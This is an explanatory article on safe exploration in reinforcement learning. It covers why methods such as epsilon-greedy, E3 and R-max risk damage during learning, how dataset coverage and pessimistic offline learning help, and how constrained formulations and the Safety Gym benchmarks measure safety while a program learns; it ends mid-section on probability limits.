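# Safe exploration: collecting training data when trial and error could cause harm

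## What exploration is and why it can do harm

Safe exploration is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by acting and observing what follows. Because the program isn't given the right answers, it has to try actions to find out what they do, and some will turn out worse than what it could already do. In a video game, a bad action loses a few points, but on a real aircraft, in a chemical plant or next to a person, a single bad action can do damage that later learning cannot undo. Researchers on safe exploration look for ways for the program to gain experience without causing such damage.

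### The vocabulary, with a helicopter

Take a small robot helicopter that has to hover at a fixed point. Its *state* is everything about the present moment that bears on what happens next: position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn. An *action* is one setting of the controls, and the onboard computer picks a new one, say, ten times a second. After each step the program receives a *reward*, a number that the designers define. Here it could be highest at the target point, shrink as the helicopter drifts away, and stay at zero after a crash. The *horizon* is the number of steps in one attempt, so a ten-minute flight has a horizon of 6,000. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over one attempt. Wind and chance make the return vary from flight to flight, so the aim is a policy with a high expected return,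 which Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, write as

U(π) = E[R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_H)]

where π is the policy, s₀, s₁ and so on are the successive states, R is the reward and H is the horizon.

The remaining piece is the *transition model*, which gives the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. It is usually the hardest piece to obtain. As Abbeel and Ng point out, the states and actions are physical facts about the machine, and the task fixes the reward and the horizon, but the transition probabilities mostly have to come from data. With an accurate transition model, the designers could compute a good policy without exploring.

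The program uses its data so far to estimate which action is best. Taking that action is *exploitation*, and taking a different one to learn from the result is *exploration*. A program that only exploits can get stuck early. If a gust spoils the best action the first time, the program may never try it again, so its low estimate of that action is never corrected. If the program only explores, it never uses what it has learned. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe this as the fundamental trade-off of the field and frame it as a choice between reward now and reward later. Neither that framing nor the standard exploration rules consider harm separately.

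### How the standard rules explore

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the program takes the action that looks best, and with probability ε it picks one at random from all the available actions. At ε = 0.1 the helicopter gets a random command about once a second, or about 600 times in a ten-minute flight. This is *undirected* exploration, because the program picks random actions without considering what it could learn from them or how dangerous they are. The rate of random actions also stays the same as the program gains experience. If one of the ten available commands flips the aircraft over, the program will keep choosing it about once in every hundred commands, even after repeated crashes. In *Active Exploration in Dynamic Environments*, Thrun and Moller compared random exploration to a child who burns itself again and again because it is in its random phase.

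Undirected exploration can also be extremely slow. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a task like a combination lock. In every state, one action leads onward and all the others lead back to the start, and the only reward is at the end of the chain. With three actions and twenty states, random choices reach the reward about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Such results are the reason for *directed* exploration, in which the program tries to reach states it has little data about.

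Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E³ (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), treats a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough to trust the statistics. In an unknown state, it takes whichever action it has tried least. In a known state, it computes two plans on a partial map, in which one extra state stands for everything unknown. The exploitation plan maximizes reward within the known part. For the exploration plan, the algorithm gives every known state zero reward and the extra state the maximum reward, then works out how best to reach the extra state within T steps. Kearns and Singh proved that at least one of the two plans is always useful. For any margin α, either some plan confined to known states comes within α of the best achievable return, or some plan reaches an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α/G, where G is the largest return possible in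 that time. As a result, the number of steps needed to learn grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

This result is elegant, but the algorithm could be dangerous on a helicopter. When E³ plans to explore, it sets the reward of every known state to zero, so it passes through states it knows are bad as readily as good ones. It assigns the highest reward to unknown states, which can include flying upside down a metre above the ground. The version of E³ that doesn't need to know the best possible return in advance explores every state it can reach in reasonable time before it exploits anything.

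*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) merged the two plans into one. Its program starts with a fictitious model in which every action in every state gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state that gives that reward forever. The program always follows the best plan for that model. Either the plan achieves near-optimal reward in reality, or it leads the program to something unfamiliar, which the program learns from. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

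R-max records the reward of an action after the first trial, but it replaces the imaginary destination with the observed one only after many trials. Suppose a command destroys the helicopter and earns zero reward. In a plan of 100 steps, the model still predicts zero reward for that step and the maximum for the other 99, which is more than almost any real flying could earn, so the program would choose the command again. The proof requires at least (4NTR/e)³ trials of each action in each state, where N is the number of states, T the planning span, R the maximum reward and e the tolerated error. With 100 states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 64 trillion trials. Nobody would run the algorithm with these worst-case figures, but the program could still crash repeatedly with a smaller threshold.

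The proofs don't rule this out because they assume, in effect, that the learner can return to states it has left. Brafman and Tennenholtz give the example of a state with one good action, where any other action leads somewhere of very low value. A learner without prior knowledge can't guess the good action, so it can learn to behave well only in states it can revisit. They add that their results are mainly of interest where every state is reachable from every other. For tasks with traps, both pairs of researchers judge a policy by its long-run average reward from the *worst* starting state. If one of the states is a wreck, which the learner can't leave and which gives zero reward, the worst case is zero for every policy. The theorem then guarantees only an average reward of roughly zero or better, and a learner that crashes a helicopter still meets that guarantee.

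Abbeel and Ng concluded that the E³ algorithm was impractical for many real systems because it would fly an autonomous helicopter with policies that lead to crashes, and might well cause an explosion in a chemical plant. Their own helicopter had first crashed with no algorithm involved, when a human pilot exploring its limits moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head disintegrated in mid-air.

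Directed exploration does not always cause more crashes. Thrun and Moller tested a simulated robot that had to cross a room with one obstacle and two equally good routes around it. Their directed method trained a neural network to predict where the robot's model of the world was inaccurate and steered the robot there. It switched back to exploitation when exploring looked too risky, for instance when the model predicted a collision.

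| Rule | Attempts | Crashes | Routes found | Remaining model error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random exploration | 10,000 | 9,993 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Exploitation only | 15,000 | 11,000 | 1 | 0.7% |
| Directed, with switching | 15,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 0.4% |

The directed method crashed least and learned most, so gathering information doesn't have to conflict with avoiding damage. Exploitation alone crashed in 73% of attempts, which shows that acting on a bad model is dangerous too. But the experiment used only one toy room, and 4,000 crashes were acceptable only because the robot was simulated. The switch also depended on predicting collisions, which the model presumably learned to do partly from earlier collisions.

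### The policy that gathers the data

So far the program has learned from its own flying, but it doesn't have to. The *behaviour policy* runs to collect data, and the *target policy* is the one the designers hope to learn from those data. The two can be identical or quite different, and in many methods they are nearly the same.

In a standard classroom exercise, a program must cross a grid from start to goal along the edge of a cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. One method, Q-learning, estimates how good each action would be if the program always acted optimally afterwards, whatever it actually does while learning. It correctly finds that the shortest route runs along the edge. But if the behaviour policy is epsilon-greedy, the program occasionally takes a random step while walking along the edge, so it keeps falling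 off. A related method, Sarsa, estimates the value of the policy the program actually follows, random steps included. It settles on a longer path away from the cliff and scores better during training, even though Q-learning learns the better target policy.

The behaviour policy can also be more cautious than the target policy, and most methods for exploring safely depend on this. It can be a human pilot, an old controller that flies badly but never crashes, or a trusted policy with small variations added. But the data must be relevant to what the target policy would do, and flights in which the pilot never banks the helicopter provide no evidence about banking.

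### The problem as stated in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Its example is an office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The aim is to keep exploratory actions from having "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration." This wording allows some harm if the knowledge is worth it. Two OpenAI researchers announced the paper in a post, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which gives the stricter example of a program learning to navigate without *ever* falling off a ledge. The two versions call for different methods, and choosing between them partly means deciding what counts as safe.

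Amodei and colleagues observe that epsilon-greedy and R-max do nothing to avoid dangerous actions, although it often seems possible to predict which actions are dangerous even with little information. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about them is safer than buying a tiger. As in Brafman and Tennenholtz's example, a learner that starts with no knowledge has to try the bad action to find out that it is bad. A safer learner therefore needs some knowledge from elsewhere, and the practical question is where to get it.

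"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that more sophisticated exploration could be more harmful than random actions. Some methods commit to one exploratory policy for a long stretch, and a coherent bad policy may do more damage than scattered bad actions. The paper reports no experiment on this, but simple arithmetic supports it. If a helicopter's program chooses between "left" and "right" at random, it will pick left twenty times in a row about once in a million tries, and most of its errors will cancel. A program committed to exploring the left will do so every time. The same is true of a combination lock, a task in which only one long sequence of actions reaches the end. Random choices almost never get there, which keeps the program from finding a reward at the end but also protects it if the end is a cliff.

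Engineers often handle these risks by writing an override. When the helicopter comes too close to the ground, a fixed routine takes over from the learned policy and climbs. Amodei and colleagues accept that this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Each override needs a failure that somebody has thought of, a measurement that detects it in time, and a response that is safe in that situation. The first requirement is easy to miss. A rule about altitude, for example, would not have stopped the rotor head from coming apart in mid-air. Engineers could add a rule limiting abrupt stick movements, and another rule after the next surprise. But for a program running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation, the list of possible failures is probably too long to write down, and accidents come from the failures that nobody thought to include.

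The harm discussed so far happens during learning, and it can occur even when the finished policy is harmless. In the cliff exercise, the agent did badly while learning but ended up with an optimal route. A robot could also learn entirely in a simulator, hurting nobody, and then knock over a real vase because its reward counted only the speed of cleaning. Amodei and colleagues classify that case as a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data, so exploring more carefully would not fix it. However, avoiding danger during training can make the finished policy less safe. A helicopter that stayed high and level throughout its training never crashed, but it also collected no data on recovering from a steep bank near the ground, so its finished policy will have no such data to draw on the first time the wind puts it there.

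## Which data a learner needs

A helicopter learning to hover needs data on the positions, speeds and tilts that a hovering policy passes through, including those a gust might cause, but not on everything a helicopter can do. The states that a good policy for the task visits with appreciable probability are called the *relevant states*. *Coverage* is how well the collected data represent the states the target policy would visit and the actions it would take. Even a million records of a parked helicopter would provide no coverage of hovering.

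### A model has to be accurate only where the policy goes

Abbeel and Ng make this exact in their simulation lemma, which compares the real system M with a model M̂ that differs from it only in the transition probabilities. Pick a policy π and a set of state-action pairs (a pair is a state together with an action taken there), and suppose that two conditions hold:

- For every pair in the set, the model's probabilities for the next state are within ε of the true ones. The measure is the variational distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.
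- When π runs on the real system, it stays inside the set for the whole attempt with probability at least 1 − η.

Then the expected return of π in the model is close to its expected return in reality:

|U_M(π) − U_M̂(π)| ≤ H²εRmax + ηHRmax

where H is the horizon and Rmax the largest possible reward per step. To see where the terms come from, imagine a real flight and a simulated one that start together. At each step inside the set, they come apart with a chance of at most ε, so over the whole flight the chance is about Hε. Once they have come apart, their returns can differ by about HRmax at most, and multiplying the two gives the first term. The second term is the chance of leaving the set, times the same worst-case loss.

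With H = 100, Rmax = 1, ε = 0.00001 and η = 0.001, each term is 0.1, so the model's estimate is off by at most 0.2, out of a possible return of about 100. The model can be completely wrong outside the set without changing this bound. Predicting how well a hovering policy will do therefore doesn't require data from flying the helicopter upside down near the ground, as long as the policy almost never ends up there.

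Inside the set, the model must be very accurate. Even ε = 0.01 makes the first term 100, and the bound then rules nothing out. Abbeel and Ng also give a number of trials that is certain to be enough when the learner estimates the probabilities by counting outcomes. For ε = 0.00001, two possible next states and a 5% chance of failure, it is about 160 billion trials of each pair. Real systems need less accuracy and fewer trials than this. The lemma treats every wrong prediction as if it could ruin the whole flight, but a helicopter that drifts a centimetre further than predicted can usually correct the drift. Engineers also tend to fit a few physical parameters that apply across many states, so they don't have to learn each state from scratch.

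Two limits of the lemma matter more for safety. First, it bounds only the error in reward, so a policy that crashes once in a thousand flights, for reasons missing from the model, can still satisfy the bound of 0.2. Second, it covers one policy at a time. If the learner uses the model to search for a better policy, it may choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about the states that policy visits.

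### Why random exploration misses the relevant states

As in the combination lock, random choices rarely reach the end of a long sequence, so nearly all the data they produce come from its beginning. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and a wrong choice ends the attempt. Of a million random attempts, about half end at the first choice, only about a thousand get past the tenth, and about one completes the task. If each wrong choice causes a crash, the learner crashes almost a million times to get that one success.

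Random choice is an easy target, but the same trouble affects any policy that the designers fix in advance. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, studied this arrangement because it is common in areas such as healthcare and driving, where the people responsible want to approve the data-collecting policy before it runs. They proved that, even with the best such policy, the number of attempts needed in the worst case grows as

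A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

where A is the number of actions, S the number of states and ε now the acceptable shortfall in return. Whatever policy the designers fix, in each state it takes at least one action with probability 1/A or less, and an unlucky task may require exactly that action every time. A policy that changes as the data come in needs only polynomially many attempts, because it can return to the furthest point it has reached and explore from there.

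Xiao and colleagues also considered collecting data with a policy that already earns almost as much as the best one. In the worst case, the amount of data needed can still grow exponentially, so running a safe, approved policy and learning the optimal one from its records may take impractically long. This result applies to the hardest task of a given size, when designers know nothing about which task they face. If they know roughly which states good policies visit, they can choose a data-collecting policy that visits those states too, and the amount of data needed then depends on how well its visits match those of the target policy.

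### The coverage coefficient

The usual measure of that match is a ratio. Let d(s, a) be the share of its time that the target policy spends in state s taking action a, and let μ(s, a) be the share of such records in the dataset. The *coverage coefficient* is the largest ratio between them:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

with the maximum over all state-action pairs. (Most theoretical papers give later time steps less weight when they compute d, which doesn't change the idea.) If the data come from the target policy itself, C is 1. If the data contain an even split between two actions and the target always takes one of them, C is 2. If the target visits a pair that is absent from the data, C is infinite.

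Suppose 90% of the data come from a baseline policy that never enters some region, and the other 10% come from an exploratory policy that spends 5% of its time there. The region then makes up 0.5% of the data. If the target policy would spend 20% of its time in the region, the ratio is 0.20/0.005 = 40. The coefficient C is the largest ratio for any single pair, so it is at least 40 and may be higher if some pairs in the region are rarer still. Typical error bounds shrink as √(C/n), where n is the number of records, so with a coefficient of 40 the learner needs roughly 40 times as many records as it would if the data came from the target policy, for the same guarantee. Doubling the exploratory share to 20% would halve the ratio.

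The coefficient compares visits to states, not whole sequences of actions. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) describe a system with one state and two actions, with data collected by choosing at random. A target policy that always takes the same action has a coefficient of 2, but the chance that random choices reproduce its whole sequence halves with every step. Methods that reweight complete sequences therefore need exponentially more data as the horizon grows, even though a moderate dataset clearly contains all the information. In the task with 20 choices, comparing visits to states doesn't help random exploration, because each state can be reached only through all the earlier choices.

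Older theory required a small coefficient for *every* policy the learner might consider. This is hard to achieve even when exploration is harmless. Jiang and Xie note that in a branching task, where every sequence of actions leads to a different place, the coefficient grows exponentially with the horizon for any dataset. In safe exploration the requirement is also dangerous, because the policies under consideration include those that crash, and covering them means collecting data on crashes. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, required coverage of only a single good policy. Learning under this weaker condition takes a method that doesn't rely on its estimates where the data lacks coverage.

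### Pessimism and offline learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy on a fixed dataset, with no further interaction, so the learner itself takes no risks until someone runs the policy. Its main difficulty is the search problem described above. The learner compares many policies using imperfect estimates, and the policy with the highest estimate is often one that the data provide little evidence about.

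Suppose a learner must choose between two ways of recovering from a gust. Pilots have tried the first 10,000 times, and it worked in 80% of cases. They have tried the second twice, and it worked both times, though its true success rate is only 30%. A learner that picks the option with the higher average picks the second. A learner that uses *pessimism*, the reverse of the optimism in R-max, values each policy by the low end of what the data allow. With a standard 95% confidence interval (from Hoeffding's inequality), the low end is about 0.79 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so the pessimistic learner picks the first.

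A pessimistic learner picks the option whose estimated range of values has the highest low end. With high probability, that option's true value is at least this low end, which is at least as high as the best option's low end. So, with high probability, the learner loses at most the gap between the best option's true value and the best option's low end. This gap is small if the data contain many trials of the best option, even if they contain few or no trials of the bad ones.

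In a task with many steps, one version subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward of each state-action pair. The penalty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the pair appears in the data. The learner then plans as usual, and long routes through unfamiliar states accumulate penalties. Jiang and Xie give a general guarantee for a more elaborate version, which keeps every value function consistent with the data and judges each policy by the worst of them. For any comparison policy π, the learned policy π̂ satisfies, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

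J(π) − J(π̂) ≲ Vmax/(1 − γ) · √(C_π · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n)

Here J is the expected return, Vmax is a limit on the return, and γ is the discount factor, which makes 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. F and Π are the sets of value functions and policies that the learner considers, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The important part is C_π, the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. The result holds for all comparison policies at once, so even if the data don't cover the optimal policy, the learner does nearly as well as the best policy the data do cover.

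The formula has no term for the data collector's skill. A clumsy pilot who visits the right states provides better data than a skilled one who visits only a small part of them. Abbeel and Ng similarly note that the proof of their theorem on learning from a teacher would still hold with only bad demonstrations, as long as those demonstrations visit good parts of the state space.

The guarantee holds only if the set F contains the true value function of every candidate policy and satisfies a further closure condition for the comparison policy. Practitioners can rarely check these conditions. Jiang and Xie report that without a closure condition, a standard method of estimating values can diverge even with unlimited data and a one-parameter set of functions that contains the true value function. Pessimism also isn't always the best rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues showed that, for a single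 decision where the data collector picks the best action more than half the time, copying the collector's most frequent choice gives an error that shrinks exponentially with the amount of data, n. The guarantee for their pessimistic rule improves only as 1/√n.

### Expert, mixed and exploratory datasets

Researchers often test these ideas on standard datasets from simulated robots that hop, walk or run. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes the usual kinds. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "expert" data from a fully trained one, and "medium" data from a policy that performs about a third as well as the expert. "Medium-expert" data are an even mixture of medium and expert data. "Medium-replay" data contain everything recorded while the medium policy was learning, so they cover many states, but the quality of the actions varies a lot.

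If skill were what mattered, expert data would always win. In 2022, Kumar, Hong and colleagues, in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared two ways of using such data. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the recorded actions and ignores rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a pessimistic offline method that lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. On three simulated robot-arm tasks, with datasets of equal size, the success rates were:

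| Task | Cloning, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data included failed attempts by a scripted expert with random disturbances. A better learning method helped somewhat on the same expert data, but switching to the noisy data helped much more, adding about 40 to 60 percentage points. This is probably because a robot trained only on clean successes has never encountered the states it reaches after a small mistake. Noisy data contain many of these states, along with actions that lead back to the task and actions that make things worse, and the learner can use the rewards to tell the two kinds of action apart.

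Kumar and colleagues support this with a coverage condition. For some threshold b and horizon H, every state-action pair that the optimal policy visits at least b/H of the time must make up at least b of the data. With H = 100 and b = 0.001, a pair that the optimal policy visits 0.001% of the time must make up at least 0.1% of the data. The data must therefore contain rare but relevant situations far more often than an expert would meet them. When this condition and some technical ones hold, the bound on offline learning's loss grows as the square root of the horizon, while the bound for cloning from the same amount of expert data grows in proportion to the horizon.

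Expert data are not always inferior. In the same study, cloning beat tuned CQL on a door-opening task with human demonstrations (86.3% against 79.1%) and on the largest maze, where it succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. Without careful tuning, CQL was often worse than cloning. One theoretical reason is that if the data match the optimal policy exactly, the only losses come from states missing from the data, where neither method has learned what to do. Offline learning gains most when mistakes are easy to correct at most moments and only a few moments, such as passing through a doorway, require one particular action. In the cliff exercise, every step along the edge requires one particular action, so learning which alternatives are good enough helps less.

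Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, collected data without a task. Their programs explored simulated bodies for a million steps, guided by measures of novelty or variety. The researchers then added a task's rewards to the records and ran offline learning on them. For a two-legged walker, they compared these data with the training records of a program that had learned to stand. The exploratory data gave 106% better performance on average across standing, walking, running and flipping. On tasks other than the one used to collect the task-specific data, a mixture with 25% exploratory data did nearly as well as exploratory data alone.

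With data this broad, an ordinary method with no pessimism (TD3) usually beat the pessimistic ones, presumably because the data had few gaps for pessimism to guard against. Such data would be harder to collect on a real machine, because the walker in these experiments was simulated and could fall over without harm. Seeking novelty can also produce less relevant data. On a task of reaching with a robot arm, purely random actions produced better data than any of the directed exploration methods, which drove the arm to low-reward positions outside its workspace. Random actions kept the arm near its starting position, which happened to be where the task was.

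More recent experiments mostly support the idea that coverage matters more than skill. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a scheduling program offline and found that random solutions were better training data than solutions from simple scheduling rules. To test whether the learning method merely suited randomness, the researchers made datasets that followed a rule most of the time but chose a random permissible action with probability ε. As ε increased, the gaps in coverage and performance between these datasets and the random one narrowed together. At ε = 0.2, the remaining difference in performance was no longer statistically significant, though only barely (p = 0.054). Some of the mixed datasets were larger than the random one, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of coverage.

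Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, tested how much of a dataset a learner needs. They took states recorded by policies of different quality, had a near-expert policy supply the right action for each state, and trained new policies by cloning. A random 1 to 5% of the records was enough for 90% of the performance of the full dataset, compared with at least 20% for common image datasets. Performance levelled off more slowly with expert data than with mixed data. Their explanation is that additional records from a mediocre policy improve the learner's accuracy mainly in states that the expert seldom visits. Their selection method does better than random choice by favouring early steps and valuable actions in rarely recorded states. Needing fewer records would help where collecting each one carries some risk, but these datasets were collected in full before any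 selection, and the method needs a near-expert policy to label them.

Robotics researchers have begun to deliberately use imperfect data. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combined expert demonstrations with aimless play, poor demonstrations and recordings of earlier policies, giving a reward of 1 to the expert data and 0 to the rest. The learner could then combine useful parts of the non-expert data to get back to states that the expert data cover. The experiments included furniture assembly on a real robot.

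### What no algorithm can recover

All these methods depend on the relevant states being somewhere in the data. Suppose a region is missing from the dataset, and two possible worlds differ only in that region. Entering it earns a reward of 1 in the first world, where it contains a shortcut, and −1 in the second, where it contains a cliff. Staying out earns 0 in both. The two worlds produce the same data, so any learning algorithm enters the region with the same probability p in both. Compared with the right choice, its expected loss is 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of these is always at least one half. More data of the same kind or a better algorithm would not lower this bound. Steier (2025) states the general result in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, consistent improvement is impossible without further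 assumptions.

Assumptions can still help a good deal. If the designers assume that the aircraft obeys the same physical equations inside and outside the region, they can use data from outside to determine the unknown parameters. For such cases, Jiang and Xie describe weaker coverage measures that can be finite even when the coefficient is infinite. But conclusions about the region then depend on an assumption that nobody has tested there, and the equations for gentle flight may stop holding in a steep dive.

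Data from a similar but different system raise the same problem in a milder form. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) presents an algorithm that starts with old data, then keeps learning on the real system. It keeps one estimate based on all the data and another based only on the new data, and uses whichever is more certain. The old data help if their coverage is good and the two systems are similar enough. As coverage gets worse, the tolerable difference between the systems shrinks in proportion. If the old data don't help, the algorithm's guarantee is the same as for learning from new data alone. However, anyone using the algorithm must know in advance how much the systems can differ, and the guarantee covers lost reward without measuring damage separately.

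Safety makes the gaps in the data especially awkward, because a careful data collector leaves out the dangerous states on purpose. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, took this case to its extreme by requiring that training never visit an unsafe state. Their behaviour policy acts at random within a set of safe states and doesn't need to be nearly optimal. A learner trained this way has no record of harm, so it could easily overestimate the value of an action that leads off a cliff. To prevent this, the method replaces the highest estimated value in ordinary Q-learning with an average that favours what the behaviour policy would do:

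target = r + γλ ln Σₐ π̃(a|s′) exp(Q(s′, a)/λ)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, Q(s′, a) the estimated future return of action a there, and λ the strength of the pull towards the behaviour policy. The term π̃(a|s′) is the behaviour policy's probability of that action, adjusted so that it is never quite zero.

The method discourages unfamiliar actions without ruling them out. For example, if λ = 1, a familiar action has probability 0.99 and value 1, and an untried one has adjusted probability 0.01 and a mistaken value of 3, ordinary Q-learning would use the 3, whereas this formula gives about 1.06. But the policy that follows from the same values still takes the untried action about 7% of the time, or about 36% if the mistaken value is 5.

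Lim and colleagues tested their method on two toy problems. On a frozen lake of 16 squares with holes in the ice, it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same safe data, and both ended up better than the behaviour policy. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it reached the best possible score in the two versions with discrete actions, where most of the competing methods failed or were unstable. It also generally tilted the pole less than methods with similar scores. In the most restricted versions, where the estimate of the behaviour policy was poor, it became too cautious and scored badly. The experiments support the claim that a learner can get a better policy from safe, mediocre data. However, both problems have well-known solutions, so a safe behaviour policy is easy to construct, and the method assumes that the safe set is given. Lim and colleagues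 acknowledge that in practice their formulation allows a small chance of visiting unsafe states.

Safe data also lack examples of recovery, as with the helicopter that always stayed high and level. *ExpertGen* (2026) notes that automatically generated demonstrations also tend to stay close to successful runs and show little recovery or failure. Its system therefore uses them only as a starting point for reinforcement learning in simulation. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) fills the gap more directly by adding collision records to an indoor robot's training data, so that offline learning can use them to avoid further collisions. Collecting these records requires some collisions, in a simulator or a real corridor. Occasional real collisions are acceptable for a slow indoor robot but usually not for a helicopter.

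## When an exploratory action counts as unsafe

Whether a collision in training is acceptable depends on how the designers define safety, and researchers have defined it in ways that can make the same action safe under one definition and unsafe under another. For example, a robot starts on the home square of a small grid and has to map its surroundings. To the north, a ledge of five squares runs above a cliff and ends in an unmapped corner. On each ledge square, the wind has a 1% chance of blowing the robot over the edge, which wrecks it. To the east, a door leads to a second room. Nothing in that room can damage the robot, but the door doesn't open from the inside.

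### A limit on expected cost

The most common definition puts a ceiling on average harm. The designers add a *safety cost* c, a signal separate from the reward that records harm or the breach of a limit. The program then has to solve

maximize E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T] subject to E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where T is the last step of an attempt and d is the highest average cost the designers will accept. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, "Markov decision process" being the usual name for a task with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it in 2019 as the standard formalism for safe exploration.

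Ray and colleagues object to the alternative, subtracting a penalty from the reward, because designers can't work out in advance which penalty gives the level of safety they want. On the grid, crossing the ledge and coming back takes ten steps, so the chance of a fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With a penalty of 100 points for a wreck, the robot loses 9.6 points per trip on average. It therefore stays at home if mapping the corner earns 8 points, but goes if mapping earns 16. Doubling the reward changes the risk the robot takes, even if nobody intended that, whereas a separate limit doesn't change with the reward.

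Somebody still has to write the cost function. If a wreck costs 1, the round trip has an expected cost of 0.096. If each step on the ledge costs 1 instead, the expected cost is 9.6, which is less than ten because a fall cuts the trip short. Critics therefore say that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. It used to be in the reward function, and now it is in the cost function. Ray and colleagues answer that programs can learn cost functions from human data, as they can rewards. They also expect a learned rule against hitting people to carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward for assembling one particular product.

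### Measuring safety during learning

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes an early test in which a robot that isn't waterproof has to cross an island. At each step, the program controlling the robot receives the distance to the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while learning. Leike and colleagues trained two standard programs for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither had a mechanism for using the distance signal, so the experiment shows how ordinary methods behave without being adapted for safety.

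OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was a larger effort, aimed at algorithms that are "safe even while learning". It has 18 simulated environments with constraints, in which a simple two-dimensional robot, a wheeled car or a four-legged robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes boxes. The environments also contain hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and the layout changes with each attempt. By default, each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. Ray and colleagues allowed an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step attempt in their experiments. They measured the finished policy's reward and cost, as well as the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps.

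The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as percentages of the figures for PPO, a standard method that ignores the cost.

| Method | Cost rate in training | Cost above the limit | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPO | 64.6% | 59.3% | 78.4% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 26.5% | 1.8% | 33.1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5% | 2.6% | 24% |

The Lagrangian methods subtract a weighted cost from the reward and raise the weight while the program is over the limit. They came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the reward, and with the four-legged robot they earned almost none. CPO, which recalculates the permitted change to the policy at every update, earned more reward but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment.

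These results are more encouraging about finished policies than about learning. A cost rate of 0.025 meets the limit on average, but over ten million steps of training it adds up to 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues note that methods of this type, which don't store old experience, must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. They also concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) proposes a measure based on how many violations occur in a row, which separates long violations from occasional ones.

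One problem is that many algorithms aim to satisfy the limit only at the end of training. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists which methods have a proof of safety during training. It lists only one with such a proof among the methods that learn by acting under a limit on expected total cost. Methods with a limit on every step usually have such a proof.

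Later experiments have been stricter. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) ran two Safety Gym tasks with a limit of 20 and found that TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO exceeded it both during training and after converging. That looks worse than the earlier result for TRPO-Lagrangian, probably in part because a policy whose average is near the limit will exceed it in many individual attempts. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the permitted cost to zero on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a successor to Safety Gym.

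### Limits on probability and severity

Robots with the same average cost can behave very differently. For example, one Safety Gym robot might bump a vase in 25 of the 1,000 steps in every attempt, while another might touch nothing in 97.5% of attempts and spend all of the remaining attempts pressed against a vase. Both have an average cost of 25, so both meet the limit.

Designers who care about catastrophes can limit their probability instead:

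P(the program enters an unsafe state at any step) ≤ δ

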